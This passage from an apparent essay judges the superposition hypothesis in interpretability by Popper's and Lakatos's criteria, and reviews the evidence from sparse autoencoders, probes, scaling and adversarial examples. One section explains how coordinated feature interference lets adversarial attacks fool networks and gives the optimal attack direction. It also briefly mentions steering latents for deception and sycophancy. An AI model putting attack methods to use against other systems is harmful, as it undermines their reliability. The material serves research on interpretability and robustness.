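Cunningham and colleagues based their case for the method on superposition in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Superposition is useful only if few features are active at once, so it should be possible to recover the features by finding a large set of directions in which each activation vector is the sum of only a few. Bricken and colleagues likewise wrote that they used more latents than neurons because they believed the layer they studied probably used superposition.

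This does not make the method circular, because the results can still count against its assumption. If activations were not sparse sums, the autoencoder would need many active latents to copy them well, and there would be no particular reason for the latents to make sense to people. But the number of latents is not a finding, because it is set before training. Training an autoencoder with 131,072 latents on 512 neurons means choosing in advance to look for more directions than neurons. Understandable latents are not specific evidence of superposition either, since methods of this kind can find interpretable features in networks without it, as Barez and colleagues note.

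### How the wording changed

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described the goals of the research at Anthropic in May 2023, between the toy models and the first large results from sparse autoencoders. Olah warns that everything in the note is extremely speculative, but the speculation is about what researchers might achieve once they have dealt with superposition. Olah treats superposition itself as a "challenge" to resolve, gives "the extensive superposition of language models" as the reason larger structures are hard to find in them, and expects those structures to be there if researchers can undo it.

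Little had happened since September 2022 to justify the change in tone. Gurnee and colleagues had used probes to find what Bricken and colleagues later called compelling examples of features that "may be" in superposition, a more guarded phrase than Olah's. In his note, Olah cites no new measurements of his own. He treats superposition as a known obstacle, although less than a year earlier Anthropic's researchers had called it a hypothesis with little evidence.

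"Towards Monosemanticity", published that October, is more careful, introducing superposition as "a hypothesized phenomenon" and "one potential cause" of polysemantic neurons. It also leaves open whether networks really consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description. But its stated aim is to extract features "from superposition", which assumes that they are in superposition.

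By the end of the paper, Bricken and colleagues are "more confident that some version of the superposition hypothesis" is true. Here the change in wording did follow new evidence. They cited the number of interpretable latents, the link between stronger activation and clearer cases of the property, the mostly sensible effects of latents on the next word, and signs of interference in the weights. The first three would also be expected of features that don't overlap, but interference is more specific to superposition.

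The superposition hypothesis gained support in 2023, but it had become less definite and was not quite the hypothesis of 2022. Work on toy models had suggested that feature directions push one another apart and spread out fairly evenly. In the language model, related features clustered together, perhaps because they had similar effects on the next word. Bricken and colleagues also considered that features might have more than one dimension, and that there might be no correct number of features.

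*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, applied sparse autoencoders to a commercial language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and obtained millions of latents. It justified this method with the superposition and linear representation hypotheses. That was reasonable, but as a result many readers encountered superposition as a premise and took the impressive list of latents as confirmation of it.

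Reviews published in 2026 again distinguish what is conjectured about superposition from what has been shown. Shi and colleagues say that nobody has measured how much superposition contributes to polysemanticity in a trained network. Barez and colleagues, in a survey with more than twenty contributors, write that for large language models superposition "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact", because polysemantic neurons can have other causes and dictionary learning can succeed without superposition.

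Even so, the same survey still treats superposition as established in places. The chapter on basic concepts states that it will not commit to any hypothesis about how networks represent information, but a page or so later it explains that neurons respond to several unrelated concepts "due to representational constraints and superposition", and cites the toy models paper. The formal definition has also become stronger. In 2022 a network in superposition had more features than dimensions, but Barez and colleagues define the hypothesis as the claim that it has far more.

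## When adding a hypothesis to save a theory is legitimate

Researchers are sometimes right to keep a theory despite contrary evidence and change one of their other assumptions instead. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about when this is legitimate, mostly with examples from physics and astronomy. Their criteria are a better way to judge the superposition hypothesis than how confidently people write about it.

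### A failed prediction leaves a choice

A theory rarely predicts anything by itself. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation do not imply where Mars will be tonight unless one adds the positions, masses and speeds of the sun and planets. Philosophers call such added assumptions auxiliary hypotheses. If T is a theory, A is an auxiliary hypothesis and O is an observation that they jointly predict, a failed prediction supports this argument:

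1. If T and A are both true, O will occur.
2. O does not occur.
3. Therefore, T and A are not both true.

Logic alone can't determine whether T, A or both are false. This is the Duhem problem, which the French physicist Pierre Duhem described in 1906. Real predictions depend on many auxiliary hypotheses, including some about the measuring instruments. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) therefore includes a series of them, A₁ to Aₙ, in the first premise. The conclusion is then only that T or at least one of the auxiliary hypotheses is false.

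The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes one of Duhem's examples. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought light was a stream of particles, and others thought it was a wave. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the opposite. Léon Foucault's experiment favored the wave theory. Duhem objected that the experiment had refuted only the combination of the particle theory and assumptions about how water acts on the particles. Physicists who cared enough could have changed those assumptions and built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result.

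The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Researchers could therefore have kept the features claim whether or not it was true, so its survival after the discovery of polysemantic neurons is not evidence for it. Its survival isn't evidence of bad faith either, because the auxiliary hypothesis is often the one that should be given up.

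### Neptune and Vulcan

In the first half of the nineteenth century, Uranus did not follow the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory and the seven known planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory but dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth planet would have to be to explain Uranus's orbit, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position.

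Mercury's orbit also didn't fit Newton's theory. The point where it comes closest to the sun shifts slightly over time, and it was shifting faster than the theory predicted. Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the shift without an extra planet.

The two proposals had the same form, and Vulcan may have seemed the more likely planet because the same kind of hypothesis had just explained the orbit of Uranus. Astronomers could not tell from the reasoning alone which proposal was right, so they had to look for the planets. Finding Neptune did not show that Newton's theory was true, since the theory that replaced it also accounts for Neptune. Adding a hypothesis to save a theory can therefore be legitimate and productive even when the theory is wrong.

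### Popper's rule

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. He accepted a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it made the whole system easier to refute, a rule that the blog post *Stanford Encylopedia Criticisms* (2010) quotes from *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. His example of a good one was Wolfgang Pauli's principle that no two electrons can occupy the same quantum state. He called changes that only shield a theory from refutation "conventionalist stratagems".

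Critics usually call such changes "ad hoc", but the term has two meanings. Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, points out that the Neptune hypothesis was ad hoc in the plain sense, because Adams and Le Verrier introduced it to solve one particular problem. Being ad hoc in this sense is not a fault. Their revised system also predicted a planet with a rough mass and orbit, which astronomers could check without observing Uranus again.

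Worrall contrasts this with a standard story about ancient astronomy. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but it sometimes stops and moves backward, which it would not do if it circled the earth on a single circle. Astronomers added a smaller circle, an epicycle, so that Mars moved around the epicycle while the epicycle moved along the large circle. According to the story, this reproduced the backward motion and predicted nothing else, which makes the epicycle ad hoc in the bad sense.

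Popper wanted to say that a good change increases a theory's content, but the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed that his definitions of content do not work. A system with eight planets contradicts a system with seven, so it cannot imply everything the old system implied and more. Worrall accepts this criticism but still thinks Popper's idea is partly right. Replacing an assumption always loses some predictions, so a working scientist should count these losses along with the gains.

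### Lakatos's research programs

Imre Lakatos thought Popper's standard would condemn too much good science. If the earth moves around the sun, as Copernicus proposed in 1543, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over a year. Nobody detected the shift until 1838. By then astronomers had long accepted that the earth moves, and Lakatos thought they had been right not to wait.

He therefore proposed to judge a whole series of theories, which he called a research program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that the theories in a program share a hard core of claims that researchers agree not to give up while they work within it. The core is surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which researchers change when a prediction fails. A program also has a positive heuristic, a rough plan for making these changes. For Newtonian astronomers,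 part of the plan was to look for another body whenever a planet left its predicted path.

A research program is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts facts that nobody expected, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate* (Duerr and Wolf, 2023) lists two further conditions. Each version must keep the confirmed successes of the previous one, and each change must follow the program's own heuristic.

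Scientists keep even a research program with serious anomalies until they have a better one. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (Buchholz and Raidl, 2022) quotes Lakatos's slogan that there is "no falsification before the emergence of a better theory". For example, astronomers kept Newton's theory despite the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and abandoned it only when they had Einstein's.

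This patience makes Lakatos's account easy to abuse because he set no time limit. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend asked, "Why not wait a bit longer?" *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (Branahl, 2024) proposes a neutral category for programs that cannot make progress because the experiments are infeasible, as in parts of fundamental physics. Interpretability researchers can hardly use that excuse, because with access to a model they can record every activation and change any weight.

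Members of a research program may also judge it too generously. Doerig and colleagues use Lakatos to defend research that treats artificial networks as models of the brain. Tiny changes to an image that would not fool a person can fool these networks. On a strict reading of Popper, this refutes them as models of human vision, but Doerig and colleagues regard it as a signpost toward better models and call their program "highly progressive". They may be right, but such a failure is useful only if the work it prompts leads to successful predictions.

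### Four tests

These accounts suggest four tests for a hypothesis that saves a theory:

- Independent motivation: researchers have some reason to believe the hypothesis besides the fact that it removes the anomaly.
- New testable content: the hypothesis makes predictions that could fail and that the competing explanations do not also make.
- Confirmation: some of these predictions come true.
- Fit with the program's plan: the program's own methods suggest the hypothesis, and it gives researchers something to do next.

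The second test is worded more strictly than it has to be. Duerr and Wolf note that philosophers disagree about what makes a prediction new. On the most lenient view, reinterpreting a known fact is enough. Superposition would then pass the test by explaining neuron 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars, but so would every other explanation of that neuron.

Applied to the two planets, the tests give the following results:

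| Test | Neptune | Vulcan |
|---|---|---|
| Independent motivation | Astronomers had already found one new planet, Uranus | The same, and Neptune as well |
| New testable content | A planet beyond Uranus, with a rough mass and orbit | A planet between Mercury and the sun |
| Confirmation | Found in 1846 | Never found |
| Fit with the program's plan | Yes | Yes |

Only confirmation separates successful rescuing hypotheses from failed ones. Duerr and Wolf make a similar point about ad hoc hypotheses. Following the philosopher Samuel Schindler, they call a rescuing hypothesis ad hoc if the theory gives no good reason to believe it, or if accepted background knowledge gives none. Either is enough, and a hypothesis can be more or less ad hoc. The hypothesis that the planet Vulcan existed was not very ad hoc in this sense, but it was false. Pauli's proposal of the neutrino was ad hoc, and physicists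 later detected the particle.

The other three tests are still useful, because scientists have to decide what to work on before the results are in. The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, and pursuing it, which means thinking it worth further work. A hypothesis that has independent motivation, new testable content and a place in the program's plan is worth pursuing, but accepting it also requires confirmation. The distinction matters for superposition because a "working assumption" can be something researchers accept or something they only pursue, and they may move from one to the other without noticing.

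### Superposition as a replacement for an auxiliary hypothesis

The circuits program fits this scheme fairly well:

- T, the hard core: features are the units of neural networks, and people can understand them.
- A, the auxiliary hypothesis: features align with neurons.
- O, the prediction: a typical neuron responds to one understandable property.

Olah and colleagues more or less identified the core when they named the claims about features and circuits as essential to the program. Neurons like 4e:55 were evidence against O, so researchers kept T and replaced A with the superposition hypothesis.

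The evidence did not force this choice, because the prediction also depends on other auxiliary hypotheses (the Duhem problem). These include the assumptions that training settles on a tidy arrangement when one is available and that observers will recognize a single concept when they see one. Rival explanations of polysemantic neurons differ over which assumption is wrong. If neurons are polysemantic because of accidents in training, the assumption about training is wrong. If a puzzling neuron represents something like entropy, the assumption about observers is wrong. But if networks use nonlinear codes, the error is in the theory's core, or at least in the claim that features are directions, rather than in an auxiliary hypothesis.

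Researchers could also have dropped A without replacing it, and said only that a feature may lie along any direction. This would have removed the conflict, but a layer has infinitely many directions, so the revised theory would have ruled out much less than the old one, making it a bad change by Popper's rule. The superposition hypothesis is a better change because it also explains why features and neurons fail to match. It implies that features outnumber dimensions, that their directions overlap, and that reading one feature picks up interference from others. Experiments can contradict each of these claims, at least if researchers can identify the features.

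The main drawback of adding the superposition hypothesis is that it makes the theory of features harder to test. When features were supposed to align with neurons, anyone could test the theory by studying what made a neuron fire. Under superposition, the same test shows very little, because the theory predicts polysemantic neurons and is also compatible with monosemantic ones.

The replacement does suit the program's plan, which was to identify features and read the weights between them. The program's members already hoped to separate polysemantic neurons into pure features, and superposition gave them a reason to expect this was possible and an idea of where to look.

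### Did anyone hold the assumption that superposition replaced?

One could object that this reconstruction invents a refutation, because the program's researchers never officially asserted A, ran into trouble and retreated. The 2020 essay allowed for features along directions other than single neurons, and it also proposed superposition. A description of neuron 4e:55 had been in print since 2017.

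The objection is correct about the chronology. Olah and colleagues published the anomaly along with the theory, so they did not change their claims later to accommodate it. Lakatos would not have found this odd, since he thought that all theories are "born refuted". But the program still relied on neurons and features mostly coinciding, even though it did not assert this. The essay's glossary says that its features are "often simply individual neurons", and its three detailed examples of features, which detect curves, changes in texture and dog heads, are all neurons. If the program had not depended on this assumption, polysemantic neurons would not have been a major challenge to it. The reconstruction is therefore accurate about the program's methods, though not about its official claims.

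### Can evidence refute a recommendation?

The features claim was partly a recommendation about how to study networks. A recommendation such as "study features" is neither true nor false, so it cannot be a premise in the argument about T, A and O, and no observation contradicts it.

This is a problem if we judge in Popper's terms, but less of one in Lakatos's, because what Lakatos called the hard core of a research programme is partly a decision about how to work. He asked whether researchers who make that decision go on to make successful predictions, and a recommendation can fail that test.

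The description of networks as consisting of features should be judged separately from the recommendation to study them as if they did. The recommendation could be useful even if the description is false, just as Newton's theory was useful for finding Neptune. A defender who answers evidence against the description by saying that the recommendation is still useful has conceded the description, and should say so. The safety argument for listing all of a network's features depends on the description being true, because a list that is merely convenient may leave out something dangerous.

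### Was the anomaly only a local surprise?

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, doubts that polysemantic neurons should have surprised anyone. Neuroscientists had reported neurons that respond to mixtures of things since perhaps 1998, and called this "mixed selectivity". Sharkey calls it a "curious deviation" that interpretability researchers expected anything else, because many of their other ideas came from neuroscience and from the connectionists, who had long worked with distributed codes.

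If Sharkey is right, A was one community's habit, and the evidence available in 2020 didn't support it. The logic of the reconstruction stays the same, because a prediction can fail for one community even if another never made it. This history helps superposition on the test of independent motivation, since sparse coding and work on word embeddings had given researchers reasons to consider overlapping codes before anyone needed them to explain 4e:55. But it also makes polysemantic neurons weaker evidence for superposition in particular, because anyone who believed in almost any kind of distributed code, even one with no more features than neurons, would have expected them.

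### Sharkey's waves and crises

Sharkey describes the field's history in terms borrowed from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. In Kuhn's model, a mature science has a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards. Researchers use it to solve puzzles until too many anomalies accumulate. This leads to a crisis, in which researchers question basic assumptions until most of them adopt a new paradigm.

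In 2020 Olah and colleagues thought that interpretability resembled the stage before a first paradigm, because researchers did not agree on what to study or how to evaluate results. Sharkey thinks that the field has had a paradigm all along, inherited from neuroscience and connectionism. Within it he sees smaller paradigms, which he calls waves:

| Period | Main work | What caused the crisis |
|---|---|---|
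| First wave, about 2012 to 2021 | Showing that networks contain structure people can interpret, often in single neurons | Polysemantic neurons |
| Second wave, from about 2022 | Superposition and sparse autoencoders | No satisfactory definition of a feature, latents that break up in larger autoencoders, mixed results on practical tasks |

By this account, superposition ended one crisis and led to another, which Sharkey dates to 2025. He calls the essay vague and handwavy, and acknowledges that some researchers do not feel there is a crisis. He also has a stake, since his team works on parameter decomposition, a method for seeking units in a network's weights, which he suggests might contribute to a third wave.

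In a comment on the essay, Adam Shai doubted that parameter decomposition departs much from the second wave. He copied Sharkey's case for it, replaced "parameter" with "activation", and got an argument of the same form for something close to existing practice. Shai also suspected that people use "feature" loosely. When they call features the fundamental units of networks, some mean representations and others mean the latents of a sparse autoencoder, usually with the unspoken condition that these must play a part in the computation. Sharkey answered that he had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, or even a new wave, and that it keeps most of the second wave's ideas. He was not sure that the question of paradigms mattered much for what researchers should do.

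Shai's remark about the word "feature" is a problem for Lakatos's scheme as well as Kuhn's. If researchers meant different things by the hard core, we can't say they protected it. We have to settle what it means before we can judge whether it survived a change, and a defense that works if "feature" means a latent may not work if it means whatever the network itself uses.

Kuhn's model is also unsuited to judging whether adopting superposition was legitimate, because it describes how a community settles on new ideas, and communities can settle on bad ones. Duerr and Wolf cite Feyerabend's complaint that he could never tell whether Kuhn was giving scientists advice or only describing what they do. The end of the first crisis shows that researchers found superposition convincing, but we use the four tests to judge whether they had good reason to be convinced.

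### The program's own standards of refutation

Olah and colleagues proposed treating interpretability as a natural science, whose claims have to be falsifiable, rather than evaluating it with benchmarks or user studies, as some researchers wanted. A claim about a whole network is usually too vague to falsify, but they called circuits "very much falsifiable", because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. For very small circuits, the prediction becomes a matter of mathematics. They admitted that claims about circuits cover much less than a network's overall behavior, but hoped that researchers could eventually build larger claims from them.

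As mentioned earlier, Elhage and colleagues set the condition that networks must be capable of superposition, and their toy models met it. This was a fair test because the models could have failed it, but it showed only that networks can use superposition, not that real ones do. Similarly, a proof that a small planet could keep a stable orbit inside Mercury's would have removed an objection to Vulcan but would not have helped anyone find it.

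Editing weights is a stronger test because it applies to real networks, but each edit tests only an individual circuit. If a prediction about a curve detector fails, researchers will revise their description of that circuit, and they will probably be right to. Only repeated failures across many circuits would begin to count against the idea that networks consist of features connected by weights.

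Superposition also makes this test harder. Because a weight between two polysemantic neurons helps connect many pairs of features, researchers have to find the features' directions before they can predict what an edit will do. If the prediction then fails, they may have misunderstood the circuit or found the wrong directions.

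## What superposition predicted and what was found

The superposition hypothesis has other consequences that researchers can test without knowing the direction of every feature. "Toy Models of Superposition" set out several of them in September 2022, before anyone had looked for them in large networks. A successful prediction is better evidence if it came before the data and does not also follow from rival explanations, such as rotated features or accidents of training.

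### Concepts spread over several neurons

If features outnumber neurons, some features should be readable only from a combination of neurons, none of which is reliable alone. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for such combinations in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property of the text, such as whether it is in French, from a network's activations. A sparse probe is limited to a few neurons, so researchers can use it to test how few are enough to predict the property.

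The clearest result in "Finding Neurons in a Haystack" concerns 21 two-word phrases that mean something different from their parts, such as "social security" and "prime factors". In the early layers, many neurons fired for one of these phrases but not for either word without the other. On a much larger sample of text, the same neurons also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

Adding up three such neurons from one layer nevertheless separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the data. The sum works because the neurons have different unrelated triggers, as in this invented example:

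| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Unrelated phrase P | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Unrelated phrase Q | 0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Unrelated phrase R | 0.3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Each neuron responds more strongly to something else than to "social security", but a cutoff of 2.5 on the sum of their responses identifies the phrase. Phrases suit this method because only one can end at any given word, so two are never present together to interfere with each other.

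Gurnee and colleagues also derived a more specific prediction from an idealized model of phrase detection in superposition, in which neurons need large incoming weights and large negative biases. When the researchers multiplied these for every neuron in every model, the early layers stood out for their large negative products, as the idealized model implied.

The toy models came before these data, but another explanation can account for part of the result. A network might have one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer players. A probe for living female soccer players would then need all three neurons, even though each has a single meaning. This explanation is less plausible for neurons that respond to so many unrelated phrases, though Shi and colleagues point out that the experiment does not rule out a combination of finer features. The experiment also used only 21 phrases,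 in layers with thousands of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that showing superposition conclusively requires identifying more features than neurons, which they did not attempt.

Their models also contained neurons that seemed to have one meaning, mostly in the middle layers. The researchers had expected this for properties of a whole passage, such as its language, because these properties are important and hard to store when other features interfere. Switching off one neuron for French raised the loss on French text by 8 percent in the smallest model, but a similar test in the largest raised it by only 0.2 percent. The neurons that seemed to have one meaning resemble those in the toy models, where the most important features kept their own neurons.

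### Directions from sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few overlapping directions, a search for sparse sums should find directions that are easier to interpret than neurons. Cunningham and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, mainly on the residual stream of two Pythia models. The residual stream is the running total to which each transformer layer adds its output.

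They scored latents using OpenAI's method, which predicts activations from a written description. They compared 150 latents with 150 directions from each of four other sources: the axes of the space, random directions, principal component analysis (which finds the directions of greatest variation) and independent component analysis (which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent).

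The latents scored much higher than all four in the early layers, but by layer 4 they were level with independent component analysis, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. Individual scores varied widely. The first five latents in one list averaged 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a latent described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

A second experiment tested the latents by their effect on the model's output rather than by descriptions of them. The model had to complete a sentence in which Alice gives a snack to someone named earlier. The researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a sentence that named a different person, and measured how close its output came to the output for that sentence. They needed to replace fewer latents than principal components to produce the same change in output. A dictionary trained without the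 sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

These results support the assumption that features are sparse. Superposition needs that assumption, but it would also hold without superposition if sparse features lay in rotated directions. A sharper test would be whether lists with more features than dimensions do better than shorter ones. The low scores of the residual stream's axes also don't count against neurons, because the stream has no activation function to make its axes special.

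"Towards Monosemanticity" (Bricken et al., 2023) is more relevant here because it studied a layer of 512 neurons. The latents were rated more interpretable than the neurons by both human and automated methods. Some latents, such as one for Hebrew script, were effectively invisible to anyone studying the neurons one at a time. We would expect this if the layer uses superposition, and it shows that inspecting neurons can miss properties that the layer represents.

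A one-layer model might have been a special case. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, therefore trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. Many latents were dead, meaning that they did not respond to anything in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or word fragments):

| Latents in the list | Dead | Live, approximately |
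|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65 percent of the variance. Some latents responded to the same thing in several languages and in pictures. One responded both to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to images of it. The researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text, so the link between the text and the images must come from the model.

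The researchers also tested steering, changing a latent's activation and observing what the model writes. The effects matched the latents' labels, including for latents related to deception and sycophancy. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that a model can represent lying without being deceptive, as Elhage and colleagues had expected when they first proposed listing features.

The proposal to search for feature directions in this way came before the data, although Elhage and colleagues doubted it would be easy in large models. But steering and multilingual latents would be just as likely if features did not overlap, so only the number of latents is specific to superposition. The millions of live latents far exceed the thousands of dimensions typical of language models, but this does not show that features outnumber dimensions unless most of the latents are separate features. The ratings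 are also weaker evidence than they seem, because autoencoders with nearly random directions do well on some of the same tests.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person would still give the same answer, but a network gives a different one. Szegedy and colleagues had already described such inputs in 2013, in the same paper that compared neurons with random directions, but the toy models suggested a new cause for them.

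Interference normally stays small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can choose combinations of features that never occur naturally. Suppose the directions of 100 features each overlap by 0.05 with that of a target feature. Activating all 100 at a strength of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the target's reading. Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the biases that filter out ordinary interference can fail against such a coordinated attack.

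Elhage and colleagues tested their toy models with adversarial attacks limited to a tenth of the average input's size. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They also suggested that an attack designed for one network might work on another if correlations in the data led both to arrange their features in the same way. They hesitated to speculate about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

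*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested both ideas with an artificial task. Each input gives the amount of evidence for each of several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because the researchers know the rule, they can check that an attack fools the network without changing the correct answer.

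The most efficient way to push the network from class j to class k is to change the input in proportion to

Eᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where E contains the weights that compress the input, and each w is the direction from which the network reads a class. In the trained networks, E stores the evidence for a class along nearly the same direction. Suppose three classes have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). Pushing from class 1 to class 2 means moving along (−1, 1), which has a dot product of −1.41 with the third direction. The attacker therefore also removes evidence for class 3, which looks irrelevant. If the third direction were (0.71, 0.71), the dot product would be 0 and the attacker would leave that evidence alone.

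Attacks found by a standard search closely matched the formula's predictions. The average cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. This match is not strong evidence for superposition, because the formula gives the best attack on any linear network, and a good search should find that attack whether or not the network's features overlap.

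The better evidence comes from changing how crowded the space is. Stevinson and colleagues measured how often networks still gave the correct answer under attack:

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 76% | 31% | 11% |
| 5 | 92% | 87% | 59% | 34% |

When there were as many dimensions as classes, the networks learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attempts fooled a network without also changing the correct answer. The results also supported the suggestion about transfer. With uncorrelated data, networks arranged the classes differently, and 5 percent of attacks on one network worked on another. With correlations that linked pairs of classes, 33 percent did. When correlations across all the classes made every network arrange them in nearly the same way, 98 percent did.

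The results for image classifiers are less favorable. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers to sort photographs into ten classes, with a narrow layer just before the output. The overlaps between class directions predicted which other classes an attack would affect. The correlation was 0.89 with 2 dimensions and only 0.16 with 10. The attacks' success, however, hardly depended on the width:

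| Dimensions for ten classes | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Giving each class its own dimension removed the vulnerability in the artificial task but made almost no difference here. Accuracy under attack fell from 20 to 15 percent of accuracy on ordinary images.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude from the flat numbers that adversarial vulnerability is not just a symptom of too little capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images did fall as the layer narrowed. That is fair, but the table also suggests that these classifiers have some weakness besides overlapping classes. It could be superposition in earlier layers, where the features are unknown, or something unrelated to superposition, such as reliance on real patterns that people cannot see. The researchers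 claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

Attempts to measure the link between superposition and robustness in ordinary networks disagree. Shi and colleagues report that Gorton and Lewis found sparse autoencoders easier to fit to more robust image classifiers, which could mean that these classifiers have less superposition. Bereska and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features from how evenly activity is spread over an autoencoder's latents, and found that this number can rise as robustness improves. Both measures depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the features.

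### Loss and width

A language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. Researchers knew this before the toy models, but superposition suggests a specific rate. If many unit vectors are spread evenly through m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. Squared overlaps determine how much interference adds to the squared error, so doubling the width m should halve the loss from interference. The square of the Welch bound is nearly the same as 1/m when features greatly outnumber dimensions. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, it is 0.009, compared with 0.01 for 1/m.

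Liu and colleagues (2025) developed this argument and found results consistent with it in toy models. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* that the argument requires features to be about equally common. Liu and colleagues also fitted the relationship to open language models. According to Shi and colleagues, Liu's team treated each token as a feature and examined only the output layer, where the model turns its final activation vector into a score for every token.

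At that layer, there are more directions than dimensions by design. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 4,096 dimensions and more than 128,000 tokens. The fit may explain why width matters there, but it does not show that features outnumber dimensions in the earlier layers, where researchers don't know what the features are.

Another explanation competes to account for why larger models do better. In what Gurnee and colleagues call the quantization model, networks learn features in order of usefulness, and larger networks learn more of them. Loss then falls because fewer features are missing, not because interference shrinks. Researchers could test the two explanations by checking whether small models lack the rarer features or represent them noisily.

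### More neurons and sparser neurons

If neurons are polysemantic because there are too few of them, adding neurons should make them less polysemantic. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into several with fewer incoming weights, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. For example, a neuron with eight incoming weights might become two with four each. On logic tasks, this reduced measures of polysemanticity and improved accuracy, most of all where neurons had been serving many features. Splitting neurons also improved several kinds of larger classifier.

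Kong and colleagues credit the gains to fewer collisions between features, but random splits worked nearly as well, so separating particular features was not necessary. Accidental sharing would also become less common with more neurons. Lecomte and colleagues estimate that doubling the neurons halves the number of polysemantic ones. The two explanations differ on whether sharing should persist once there are as many neurons as features.

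In the Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues found that on average a property became readable from fewer neurons as the models grew. The number of neurons fell for programming languages and facts about people, but hardly changed for parts of speech and two-word phrases. Some features also seem to split. A large model might replace one neuron for capital letters with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and all-caps shouting online. Larger models have more neurons but probably also learn more features, so the superposition hypothesis does not predict whether their neurons will be less polysemantic overall.

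The superposition hypothesis makes a clearer prediction about mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into blocks, called experts, and run only a few blocks for each input. In an ordinary network, a neuron uses computation even when it is inactive, so reserving one for a rare feature is wasteful. A mixture-of-experts model can skip its neurons for German when it processes French. Elhage and colleagues reasoned that if only active neurons used computation, a network could replace each polysemantic neuron with several dedicated ones without using more computation. They therefore expected mixture-of-experts models to have less superposition.

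This would be a good test because the prediction came first and explanations based on useful mixtures give no reason to expect the predicted result. Researchers would still need to account for accidental sharing, which should also decline in models with more neurons. The 2022 paper mentions a preliminary comparison of costs but gives no method or figures. Four years later, Shi and colleagues found no direct test of the prediction.

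### Computing with overlapping features

Elhage and colleagues suggested that a real network can be a noisy simulation of a larger one. This is possible only if the network can compute new features while they overlap, not just store them. Their absolute-value model did this on a small scale. Later theoretical work, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, shows that computing features takes many more neurons than storing them.

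Adler and Shavit (2024) considered networks that receive features that are either on or off, and compute combinations such as "A and B". Their lower limit comes from counting:

1. Suppose one network design must be able to compute d combinations and deliver them in any order, depending on its weights.
2. There are d! possible orders, so the weights must hold about d log₂ d bits to specify one of them.
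3. A layer that connects m neurons to m others has m² weights. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, the network holds a number of bits proportional to m².
4. The width m must therefore grow at least as fast as √(d log d).

For a million combinations, specifying the order takes about 18.5 million bits. A single layer with one bit per weight would need about 4,300 neurons to store that many bits. Adler and Shavit also built networks that come close to this limit when at most two inputs are on.

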